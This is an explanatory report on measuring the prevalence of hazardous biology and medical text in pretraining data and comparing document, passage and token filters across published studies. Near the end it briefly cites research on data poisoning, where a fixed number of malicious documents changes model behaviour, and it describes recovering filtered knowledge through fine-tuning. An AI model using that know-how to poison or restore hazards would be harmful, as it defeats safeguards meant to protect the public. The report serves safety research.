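| O'Brien and colleagues | 8.42% | Documents that a list of biology terms flagged | Documents in the main training set |
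| Mendu and colleagues | 4.1% | Pages that a language model judged toxic | Pages sampled from Common Crawl |
| Maini and colleagues | A rate for each category | Occurrences of listed phrases | Millions of tokens |

The third and fourth rows are both based on document counts, but their subjects, labelling rules and corpora all differ, so they don't show that biology-related hazards are twice as common as toxic pages. The 18% and 20% figures for medicine can't be used to estimate how much text a biology filter would flag, because medicine is a far more common subject than weapons-related biology. Converting a phrase rate into a share of documents or tokens requires information about where the phrases occur.

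Comparisons within one study are safer. O'Brien and colleagues' three shares for the second set differ only in the filter. Each stricter rule removes a subset of the documents that the looser one removes, so counting in tokens would keep the shares in the same order, though it could change the ratios between them. Mendu and colleagues used the same labeller and unit for all three corpora, so their document figures are comparable if the labeller makes similar errors on each corpus. Counting tokens could change the order of the corpora, because toxic pages may be longer in one than in another.

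Comparing the two training sets in O'Brien and colleagues' study is riskier, even though both used the same term list. The list alone flagged 8.42% of documents in the main set and 9.36% in the second set. But the average document in the main set is more than twice as long as in the second, and flagged documents may differ from the average by different amounts in each set. The main set could easily have lost a larger share of its tokens than the second set.

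### What developers disclose

Developers of the most capable models have generally revealed less than these researchers. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several of these developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what or how much they had filtered, how they did it or how they judged the result. Without a number, an outsider can't tell whether such a filter removed a few thousand papers or a tenth of the corpus.

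Developers can publish removal figures without revealing the text they removed. For example, *Olmo 3* reports that filters for language, quality and blocked web addresses cut its web data from 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, a reduction of about 85%. The share of tokens removed is hard to infer from this figure because the filters targeted both very short and very long pages. As the *FLUX* counts show, those two kinds of filter can have opposite effects on the average length of the remaining documents. Publishing token counts from before and after filtering would have shown the share of tokens removed.

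A statement that a filter "removed 1% of the data" is ambiguous. If it means 1% of documents, the percentage of tokens removed could be several times higher or lower. If it means 1% of tokens, the count could include whole documents or only hazardous passages. The 1% could also be a limit that the developer set in advance, like the 20% in the medical experiments, in which case it would show how much text the developer was willing to lose.

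### What to report

A useful report gives raw counts as well as percentages, so readers can recalculate the shares and catch errors like the ones in the *FLUX* list. It also specifies the filtering stage at which the researcher counted, and whether repeated text counts once or every time. Any figure fixed in advance, such as a token budget, needs a label saying so.

A report should describe its labelling rule specifically enough for someone else to apply it. "We used a classifier" is too vague. The report should give the definition of the subject, the threshold, the method for turning passage scores into document labels, and the error rates on text like the corpus. If two labellers contributed to the figures, as in Rathi and Radford's breakdown, it should also state which labeller produced each figure.

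The tokenizer matters most when readers compare raw counts or passage lengths between studies. O'Brien and colleagues used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, Rathi and Radford used cl100k_base, and *FLUX* used GPT-2's, so a billion tokens is a slightly different amount of text in each study. Transferring labels between tokenizers can also change which text is labelled. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens from Google's Gemma tokenizer, then transferred the labels to cl100k_base tokens. If a medical token overlapped only part of a new token, they labelled the whole new token medical, which would raise the medical share slightly.

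The lengths of flagged documents are the easiest item to forget, and without them readers had to guess about the second training set. The mean length is enough to convert a document share into a removed-token share. The median and the longest lengths show whether a few books account for most of the removed tokens.

The list below shows what a researcher could report for the invented corpus. The intervals assume the researcher labelled the sample described earlier (2,700 web pages, 600 papers and 40 books) without errors.

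| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 1,000,000 documents and 1,352 million tokens, before hazard filtering, with each stored record counted once |
| Unit | Documents: 880 hazardous, or 0.088%. Tokens: 334,000 hazardous, or 0.025% |
| Labelling rule | A document is hazardous if any passage in it is hazardous, with the written definition, threshold and error rates attached |
| Passage length | 500 tokens, with no hazardous stretch split between passages: 980 hazardous passages, or 0.036% |
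| Tokenizer | The name and version, with the same tokenizer used for every count |
| Lengths of flagged documents | Mean 22,545 tokens, median 8,000, longest 150,000; books make up 11% of flagged documents and 76% of their tokens |
| Removed-token share | 19.84 million tokens, or 1.47%, if a filter deletes every hazardous document whole |
| 95% interval | About 0.03% to 0.15% for document prevalence, and 0.5% to 2.5% for the removed-token share |

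## Matching the unit to what a filter removes

A developer who has labelled a corpus can delete whole documents, cut out passages or hide individual tokens from the model. To predict how much text they will lose, the developer needs a different prevalence figure for each operation. The table shows the loss from each operation for the invented corpus of a million documents, assuming every label is correct.

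| Operation | Figure that predicts the loss | Tokens lost | Harmless tokens among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents | Removed-token share | 19.84 million | 19.51 million |
| Cutting out 500-token passages | Passage prevalence | 490,000 to 820,000 | 156,000 to 490,000 |
| Hiding tokens | Token prevalence | 334,000 | None |

The range for passages runs from the most favorable cuts to random ones. With an imperfect classifier, one can predict the loss by calculating the same figures from flagged units instead of hazardous ones.

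The hazard left behind depends on token prevalence in all three cases:

hazardous tokens left, as a share of the corpus = token prevalence × (1 − recall)

Recall has to be counted in tokens for this formula, even if the filter deletes documents.

### Deleting documents

Suppose a document filter catches 90% of the 880 hazardous documents in the invented corpus and misses 88. If the missed documents are all papers, 26,400 hazardous tokens stay in the corpus, and if they are all books, 52,800 stay. Document recall is 90% in both cases, but token recall is 92% in the first and 84% in the second.

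O'Brien and colleagues measured how deleting documents affects a model's knowledge of weapons-related biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 550 billion tokens, applying different filters to the main training set and the smaller second set. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, an expert-written public exam of proxy knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

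The team used two versions of the exam. In the first, the model saw all four options, and the team left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each option separately, so it couldn't compare them. The general score is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

| Filter on main set | Filter on second set | Proxy exam, options shown | Proxy exam, answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
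|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| List | List | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| List | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Every filter lowered scores on the second version of the exam to about the level of guessing. On the first version, the filters removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspected this when another kind of attack raised scores on only the first version.

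The differences between the four filters are too small to rank them. With 868 questions in the first version, a score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the team trained only one model per filter. On the second training set, the list alone deleted nearly twice as many documents as the list and classifier together. The extra deletions made no clear difference to the proxy scores, probably because most of those documents were harmless. The team also trained a model with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, which deleted by far the fewest documents. Including that model would make the comparison most informative, but the team's table of filter results omits it.

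Two of the filtered models appear to beat the unfiltered one by more than a point on the general average, mostly because of their scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues give LAMBADA scores of 47% and 52% in different tables for what seems to be the same unfiltered model, so the test is noisy. Without LAMBADA, the unfiltered model averages 59.0% and the filtered models average between 58.3% and 59.2%.

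Filtering leaves a model with less text to train on unless the developer replaces what was deleted. When the classifier checked the second set, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. The model trained this way, with the list filtering the main set, scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained with the list alone filtering both sets. It is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from deleting fewer documents and how much from the extra biology.

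A developer can use the removed-token share to calculate how much replacement text to find. In the invented corpus, the developer would need 19.84 million tokens. Replacing 880 deleted documents with 880 average ones would supply only 1.2 million.

Chen and colleagues also added examples from a larger pool to their filtered data, so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. Their filter for text about weapons of mass destruction lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would again score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported this result for one of them, but they did not say what share of documents or tokens the filter deleted at that threshold, so their result can't show how much knowledge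 a model loses when a given share is removed.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text, in this case 305 million tokens of proxy papers. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But when the team gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it well. Whatever unit it removes, a filter controls only what the model learns in training, so a low prevalence of hazardous text in the training data does not protect against a user who supplies that text.

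### Cutting out passages

Cutting out a passage keeps the rest of the document, so the virology paper would lose only its one hazardous paragraph. If passages vary in length, the share of text removed is passage prevalence multiplied by the mean length of flagged passages and divided by the mean length of all passages. Document prevalence needs the same correction, using document lengths.

The main risk is that a fixed-length cut may split the hazardous paragraph and the classifier may flag only one half. Counting by passage would then show a success even though perhaps 150 hazardous tokens stay in the corpus. Harmless text around a removed passage can also stop making sense, for example when the next paragraph begins "Using this method".

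*Dolma*, the 2024 open corpus whose toxicity filter removed single sentences, used mixed units for personal data. Its filter searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. In a document with five or fewer, it replaced each one with a placeholder and kept the rest of the text. It deleted any document with six or more.

A single prevalence figure can't describe such a rule. Suppose 1,000 web pages contain one address each and ten directory pages contain 100 each. Each group holds 1,000 addresses, but the rule would edit the 1,000 pages and delete the ten. If each address is ten tokens long and each page 1,000, the developer loses 10,000 tokens from each group. A report that counted only deleted documents, or only edited ones, would miss half of the loss.

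The same idea could work for hazardous biology. A developer might cut the hazardous passages from a document that has one or two, and delete any document with three or more. The virology textbook would lose one paragraph, while a manual that is hazardous throughout would be deleted. The rule would also give some protection against hazards that an author spreads over many passages, as long as the classifier recognised at least three of them. None of the training experiments by O'Brien, Chen, Rathi or Glarou and their colleagues tested a rule like this.

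The closest evidence on passages comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained one of their token classifiers on sentence labels and used it to filter training text for models of up to 521 million parameters. It worked slightly worse than a classifier trained on token labels, and the gap grew with model size. Because the filter still hid individual tokens, the experiment shows that sentence labels are good enough to train a token filter, but not how well a filter that deleted sentences would work.

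Some developers now rewrite harmful text instead of removing it. Maini and colleagues, for example, had a language model rewrite harmful web text so that it discussed the subject responsibly. This suits toxic language, where the developer wants the model to know about a subject and behave well. Rewriting works less well for hazardous methods, because even a responsible explanation can still teach the model the method.

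O'Brien and colleagues tried replacing true information with false. They had a language model write two versions of the proxy papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes that repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. Mixing these papers into the second stage of training gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy exam. The team suspected that any biology-themed text had helped the models guess better. The false papers would have counted as harmless in a prevalence count because their instructions were wrong.

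Rewriting also changes the denominator. If a 300-token hazardous paragraph becomes a 600-token harmless one, the document count stays the same and the token count rises. A developer who rewrites text should relabel the output, because the rewriting model may leave some hazardous content in.

### Hiding tokens

Rathi and Radford tested two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens, but training does not reward it for predicting them. In the virology paper, the model would read all 12,000 tokens and learn to predict 11,700 of them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the 300 hazardous ones.

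Token prevalence predicts how many prediction targets are lost under both loss masking and removal, but the two methods differ in how much hazardous content the model can still learn. Loss masking leaves a hazardous paragraph in the context, where it can help the model predict the harmless sentence that follows, so training can still teach the model something about the paragraph. Removal prevents this, but the remaining text loses some of its context.

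They wanted to keep medicine, the target domain, out of the model while preserving knowledge of biology, the nearest retained domain. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. A good filter gives a high loss on medical text and a low loss on biology text.

Rathi and Radford's fairest comparison of document and token filtering used models with 521 million parameters. They varied each filter's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model at each setting. At any given loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology text. This is the best direct evidence that token filtering does less collateral damage than document filtering.

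However, their test texts favoured the token filter. Before measuring medical loss, Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from the medical articles with the labelling method they had used to train the token classifier. They cleaned the biology articles in a similar way. The medical score therefore mostly measured loss on the kinds of token that the filter hid, and the biology score left out words that the two subjects share. A token filter that made a model worse at predicting those shared words would look better on this test than in use.

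**What a slowdown of 7,000 means.** For their largest models, Rathi and Radford report that token removal slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. They calculated the factor in three steps:

1. They measured the filtered model's loss on medical text.
2. They used their unfiltered models of different sizes to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.
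3. They compared that amount with the computation they had spent on the filtered model.

A factor of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The experiment did not measure how long a filtered model would need to learn medicine or count medical facts.

Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with the square of model size. On medical text, the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters performed like an unfiltered one with about 330 million, and the token-filtered model performed like an unfiltered one with about 22 million. Their main series included no model as small as 22 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

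Ratios of computation also magnify differences in loss. Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in computation. A 30-fold slowdown would then correspond to a loss 17% above the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss 50% above it. Measured by loss, the token filter would still be much more effective, but not by the factor of more than 200 that separates the two slowdowns.

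The two filters also left different amounts of medical text, because Rathi and Radford set each threshold where that classifier's own F1 was highest. By the earlier estimates, medical tokens made up 11% to 32% of the corpus, and the document filter deleted medical tokens equal to about 9% of the corpus, so between a fifth and seven-tenths of the medical tokens would have remained. A lower threshold would have left fewer but deleted more harmless text. The sweep from 3% to 50% is therefore a better comparison of the units than the factors of 30 and 7,000, which come from two particular filters.

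Results on medical questions show the same pattern as the losses, but with a smaller gap between the filters. Both filters made the largest models score close to chance on two medical exams. On one of those exams and on MMLU's medical subjects, the token-filtered models did somewhat worse than the document-filtered one. They also gave far fewer correct answers to open questions about health, a drop that Rathi and Radford put at tenfold in their text and up to twentyfold in a caption.

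Token removal also had an advantage when Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think a token-filtered model can easily distinguish words it was trained to predict from words it was not.

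A filter's effect also depends on when it is applied. When Rathi and Radford trained without a filter for the first 40% of the run, filtering became about ten times less effective by their compute-based measure. The share of tokens removed over the whole run doesn't show when they were removed, so developers who filter only some stages should report the share for each stage.

### A second comparison in medicine

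Glarou and Jaggi compared the two kinds of filter again, as baselines for their own method. Their document filter had the fixed limit of 20% of tokens described earlier. For their largest models, with about a billion parameters, the token filter had the same limit and replaced 20% of tokens with placeholders. Because they set both limits in tokens, the lengths of the deleted documents did not affect how much text each filter removed.

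The table gives the results for the largest models. All the losses are changes from an unfiltered model, and the first three come from exam questions.

| Measure | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on medical questions | +1.27 | +3.04 |
| Loss on biology questions | +0.44 | +1.01 |
| Loss on general questions | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Loss on general web text | −0.02 | +0.06 |
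| Fine-tuning tokens needed to regain the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles | 0.10 million | 0.23 million |

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, token filtering suppressed medical knowledge more than document filtering did and made it harder to relearn, but it also did more damage to biology knowledge. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering was gentler on biology, because they compared filters at the same medical loss and Glarou and Jaggi did not. Token filtering raised the loss on medical questions 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, and the loss on biology questions 2.3 times as much. At the three smaller model sizes, both increases were between 1.6 and 2 times as large under token filtering.

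The token filter was therefore stronger, with about the same balance between medicine and biology. To find out which unit is better, Glarou and Jaggi would have had to delete more documents until the medical losses matched. They varied the strength of the token filter but tested document filtering at only one strength.

Other settings differed too. For the smaller models, Glarou and Jaggi hid 15% of tokens instead of 20%. They had chosen that share to match the side effects of their own method, not those of document filtering. Their token classifier's F1 was highest when it flagged only 9.2% of tokens, so hiding 20% must have included many that were not clearly medical. The document filter was also deliberately broad. It caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it deleted were not medical.

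The measure of general web text favours document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi took it from documents that had passed the document filter, the same kind of text that the document-filtered model trained on. Both models also trained on the same number of tokens, but other text from the corpus replaced the deleted documents, while placeholders apparently made up a fifth of the token-filtered model's total, leaving it fewer ordinary words to train on. This may be why document filtering slightly improved the loss on general text.

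The difference between 0.10 million and 0.23 million fine-tuning tokens is only about three steps, because each step used 40,960 tokens. The document-filtered model needed two or three steps to relearn the filtered material, and the token-filtered model needed five or six. In Rathi and Radford's experiment at 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed almost nine times as many tokens as a document-filtered one, and a model trained with loss masking needed twice as many. Both studies found that token filtering is harder to undo than document filtering, but by different amounts.

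Neither count shows how soon a model can answer medical questions again. When Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model with 521 million parameters had regained the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles, its loss on medical questions was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than before fine-tuning. For the token-filtered model of the same size, the gap shrank only from 2.64 to 2.34. The models probably picked up the articles' style and common vocabulary in a few steps, but not the knowledge in them. This may also explain why document filtering seems so fragile here, when O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. O'Brien's team measured answers to exam questions rather than loss on articles, and their models were much larger.

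Every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi's own method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of the deleted documents. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone. In smaller models, Glarou and Jaggi also tried applying these steps only to the medical tokens in the documents. Those models were somewhat easier to retrain than when the steps applied to whole documents, possibly because of errors in the token labels. A developer who uses this method needs two figures, one for the text left out of training and one for the text trained against.

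### Reasons to delete whole documents

Labelling documents takes less work than labelling tokens, but it saves only a modest amount of computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their full filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Running Rathi and Radford's token classifier over the same 550 billion tokens would take about 1.6%, assuming the usual two operations per parameter per token. Most of the difference arises because the keyword list in O'Brien and colleagues' filter clears over 90% of documents, so the document classifier doesn't have to process them.

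Deleting whole documents also leaves the remaining ones intact. If a filter instead replaces a passage in a virology paper with 300 placeholders, the model has to predict the sentences that follow without seeing the removed text. One such gap hardly matters, but a filter that hides scattered words throughout a paper could make much of it incoherent. The developer would then keep most of the tokens but lose some of their value for training.

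The strongest reason to remove whole documents is that a hazard can be spread over several passages that each look harmless. A token filter with a narrow context will leave them all in, while a document filter that recognises the combination will remove them together. Deleting the document also removes summaries, captions and references that might help a model reconstruct a missing paragraph. By this argument, removing some of the 11,700 "harmless" tokens in the virology paper provides a safety margin.

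A developer can combine document and token filtering. In the invented corpus, half of the text in each hazardous web page is hazardous, so deleting those 200 pages removes 200,000 tokens, of which only 100,000 are harmless. Hiding tokens in the hazardous papers and books would remove another 234,000. The total would be 434,000 tokens, compared with 334,000 for token filtering alone and 19.84 million for document filtering alone. The developer could still delete any paper or book whose hazardous content was too spread out to isolate.

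### From medicine to biological weapons

Results for medicine may not carry over to biological weapons, because medicine is a much more common subject. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marks 18% of the documents in their corpus as medical, while proxy knowledge makes up roughly 1% of O'Brien and colleagues' main set.

False flags matter much more when the target text is rare. Suppose a token classifier catches 90% of target tokens and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 10% of tokens are medical and those are the target, 91% of its flags are correct. In the invented corpus, where 0.025% of tokens are hazardous, only 2% are correct. The filter would hide 13.8 million tokens, not far below the 19.84 million that a perfect document filter would delete. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 4,500 harmless tokens.

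Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. A classifier for hazardous biology might do much better on average, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology, but its mistakes would probably cluster in virology and immunology. Running the token classifier only on documents flagged by a filter that uses less compute would prevent mistakes in the rest of the corpus, but not in those two subjects.

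The target text is also distributed differently. Rathi and Radford's document filter deleted roughly one harmless token for each medical one, whereas document filtering in the invented corpus deletes 58 harmless tokens for each hazardous one. Token filtering could therefore keep a larger share of the text that document filtering deletes for hazardous biology than it did for medicine. The total saving would still be small, since document filtering removes only 1.47% of the corpus.

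That small share could include much of the material on a particular subject. If 1,000 of the 29,000 papers are about virology and all 580 hazardous papers are among them, deleting whole documents would remove 58% of the virology papers. Average scores on general tests would barely change. Chen and colleagues found that when their filter was too aggressive, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. A comparison of filters for hazardous biology should therefore test virology and neighbouring subjects separately.

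Medical filtering also removed ordinary vocabulary. One of Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models, when asked how adults get botulism, attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. It had never been trained to predict the word "botulism" in a medical sentence. A developer who filters out only hazardous methods would leave the names of diseases, organisms and laboratory techniques in thousands of other documents. The filtered model would then predict most of the words in a hazardous paragraph nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Its slowdown, measured by average loss, could be far below 7,000 even if it lacked the few details that matter. Exam questions about those details would be a better test than average loss.

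So far, the published results on weapons-related biology come from document filters, and the direct comparisons with token filters come from medicine. A developer could compare the two on weapons-related biology by running both on O'Brien and colleagues' training sets and adjusting them until the proxy scores matched. Any remaining differences in virology and general biology scores would then show how much more knowledge of those subjects is lost with one unit than with the other.

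## Matching the unit to what a model learns from

Token prevalence is a better predictor of what a token filter would hide than of how much a model would learn if that text stayed in. A model learns more from some hazardous tokens than from others, and it can also learn from text that nobody would label hazardous.

### Training sequences

During training, a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. The error at a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A training program averages these errors over a batch of text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average.

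Developers first cut the text into sequences of fixed length. Rathi and Radford used sequences of 2,048 tokens, so their models would process the 150,000-token virology textbook as about 73 separate sequences. Each training step covered 160 sequences, so the hazardous paragraph would make up less than 0.1% of the tokens in its step.

Sequence length also limits how much context the model has. Suppose the textbook defines an abbreviation 5,000 tokens before the hazardous paragraph. A labeller who reads the whole chapter will understand the paragraph, but a model trained on 2,048-token sequences has to predict it without the definition. Training can still connect the two indirectly, because all 73 sequences adjust the same parameters. The definition and the paragraph could fall in the same sequence if sequences were 8,192 tokens long.

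Tokens in the same sequence differ in how strongly they change the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) that the adjustment from each token includes the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. This factor is 0.9 for a token given 10% and 0.01 for one given 99%, so the less predictable token changes the model 90 times as much, other things being equal. The predictable words in the hazardous paragraph therefore count fully towards token prevalence but change the model very little.

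### Evidence for small units

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, provided some early evidence that short fragments can teach a model. Rathi and Radford recount that its training documents were in English but occasionally quoted a little French, and that GPT-2 learned basic French from them. A count of French documents would have missed the French text it learned from. This is weaker evidence that fragments can teach hazardous biology, because French fragments all teach the same language, whereas fragments about different laboratory methods may not reinforce one another.

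Researchers have since tried to measure which training text a model's answers depend on. An influence estimate predicts how much a particular answer would change if the developer removed one piece of text and retrained the model. Retraining for every piece would cost far too much, so researchers approximate the result from the finished model:

influence = *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(training text)

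Here *g* is the gradient, a list of how much the error would change with each of the model's parameters. If the two gradients point in similar directions, adjusting the model to predict the training text also makes the answer more likely, and the influence is high. *H*, the Hessian, corrects for how the parameters' effects depend on one another. It is too large to use exactly in a language model, so each method approximates it differently.

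A document's gradient has one term per token, so researchers can divide the document's influence score among its tokens. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023 and, according to Rathi and Radford, found that influence varied substantially between tokens of the same document.

Yu and colleagues tested how much information a document-level score loses. They had a language model write documents about invented facts and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on them, so they knew which documents the model learned each fact from. They checked whether influence scores ranked those documents highest. In one test, each fact had 50 documents, and the training set also held many irrelevant documents that resembled the questions. A simple method found 1% of the right documents when it averaged over every token. It found 30% when it used each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, 35% when it used all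 the tokens but dropped the factor 1 − *p*, and all of them when it made both changes.

The evidence for each fact was therefore in a few tokens, and averaging over the document obscured it. Documents written to teach a single fact may concentrate the evidence more than real text does. On a benchmark of real facts, the team deleted the highest-scoring documents, retrained the model and measured the loss in accuracy. Using ten tokens instead of all of them changed that loss by at most six percentage points. Another token-level method, described in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), highlights complete phrases, such as "centered on the city of Rome".

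A token's score does not predict the effect of deleting only that token, a caution that Yu and colleagues repeat from Grosse's team. The model's internal representation of each token depends on the text before it, so deleting one number from a protocol could also change what the model learns from the next sentence.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence estimates by retraining models. They trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For facts that only the model with those sentences learned, they examined the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. Only 19% of these named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% named just one. The team attributes part of this to its scoring method, which favoured very short sentences.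 But a model may also learn that "Paris" is a likely answer from many sentences that mention Paris alone, which someone labelling text that states the fact would not mark.

### Exposures to a fact

A prevalence figure does not measure how often the same fact recurs. Some researchers instead count exposures, the number of times a model encounters a particular fact during training.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the relevant training documents for thousands of trivia questions. A document was relevant if it mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data had ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it had 10,000.

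On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on those with few relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The team also deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so the deletion made little difference there.

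Document counts only roughly measure how often a model sees a fact. When Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Ten relevant documents may therefore provide only about three exposures to the fact. Counts can also be too low, because a book that states the fact 20 times counts as one document. Researchers have not settled on one unit here either. *LMEnt* (2025) lists earlier studies that counted documents, co-occurring terms or short sequences of words.

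Recall seems to rise with the logarithm of the number of exposures. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a roughly linear relationship between recall and the logarithm of exposures at six stages in the training of OLMo, an open model. BLOOM's accuracy likewise rose about 30 percentage points over three tenfold increases in relevant documents, or about 10 points for each.

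If a hazardous fact with 10,000 exposures followed the same pattern, removing 90% of them would lower accuracy by only about 10 points. A filter would have to remove 99.9% of them to bring accuracy down to 25%. The fall in token prevalence would therefore greatly overstate the fall in accuracy. Most hazardous methods probably start with far fewer exposures, where accuracy is already low.

A protocol also contains more than one fact. If it depends on ten details and a model has an independent 55% chance of recalling each, the model recalls all ten only 0.25% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a model that is good at biology might infer some of the missing details.

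In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of up to 500 million parameters on invented biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people. They controlled the number of exposures directly, presenting each piece of knowledge 1,000 times. If a corpus repeats each piece, this takes fewer than 1,000 passes. With this much repetition, models learned nearly everything if they had at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of knowledge. A 300-token protocol contains at most about 5,000 bits, so even a small model has room for it. If a model failed to learn the protocol, too few exposures would be a likelier reason than too little capacity.

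The researchers chose to use 1,000 exposures, so the experiment does not imply that a fact needs that many. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph et al., 2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact. Christoph and colleagues trained models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and measured how recall varied with the number of times a model encountered a fact, without looking for a minimum.

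The effect of one exposure also depends on what the model already knows. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes training existing models further on documents with updated facts. The models briefly learned new facts about places that were common in their original training data, but little or nothing about rare ones. Similarly, a model that already knows a lot of ordinary virology may learn more from a hazardous paragraph than one that does not. Timing may matter too, because the kinds of text that move a model most towards its final state change as training proceeds, according to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

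### When a fixed number of documents is enough

Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models and training sets grow. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters. If 500 documents were enough, they would make up 0.05% of a million-document corpus but only 0.0005% of a corpus 100 times as large. The lower percentage would be falsely reassuring, so a developer would need to know the absolute number.

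This finding may not apply to knowledge. An attacker can write every malicious document to teach the same simple habit, which the rest of the corpus neither teaches nor contradicts. Hazardous documents, by contrast, cover many different methods, and their authors did not write them to train a model. Some of what they teach also overlaps with ordinary science, so a model could need fewer hazardous documents to learn it.

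The effect of a given number of documents depends on model size, at least for trivia. In Kandpal and colleagues' study, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents. Larger models may therefore need fewer documents to learn a fact.

### Why hazardous tokens do not add up

Token prevalence gives every hazardous token the same weight, as if each contributed equally to what the model learns. Rathi and Radford distinguish text that contains knowledge of the target domain from text that improves the target capability. Their classifier detects medical knowledge because labellers can recognise it, but they ultimately want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine.

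The two kinds of text only partly overlap. The web page about hydroponic farming, for example, contains medical tokens but would hardly improve a model's diagnoses. A lesson on converting units of concentration contains no medicine but could improve its answers about doses. Selecting documents by their measured influence might reduce the mismatch, but Glarou and Jaggi point out that even measured influence only estimates what the model will finally learn from the remaining text.

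**Learning from other text.** A model can sometimes infer a fact after a developer has deleted the text that states it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) studied facts that appeared in only one Wikipedia article, comparing a model trained on that article with one retrained without it. The retrained model could no longer predict some of the facts, but it still gave others a higher probability than plausible wrong answers. It had probably inferred them from general knowledge or a similar article.

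Sindlinger and colleagues' totals suggest that this is common for simple facts. Their Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested. When they deleted the supporting sentences and retrained, the new model failed on 261 of those facts but still got about 400 right. Their search may have missed some supporting sentences, and the new model may have guessed some answers from the list of options. A precise quantity in a laboratory method would be harder to guess than a country's capital. Still, a count of the sentences their search found would have fallen to zero even though the new model got most of the facts right.

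*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests whether a model can recall a fact in Persian after learning it from English text. One version of the Persian training data omits every sentence that names both halves of a fact, and a stricter version omits every sentence that names its subject. A control version omits random sentences. Developers could use a similar control when testing a hazard filter, to separate the effect of removing hazardous text from the effect of having less text.

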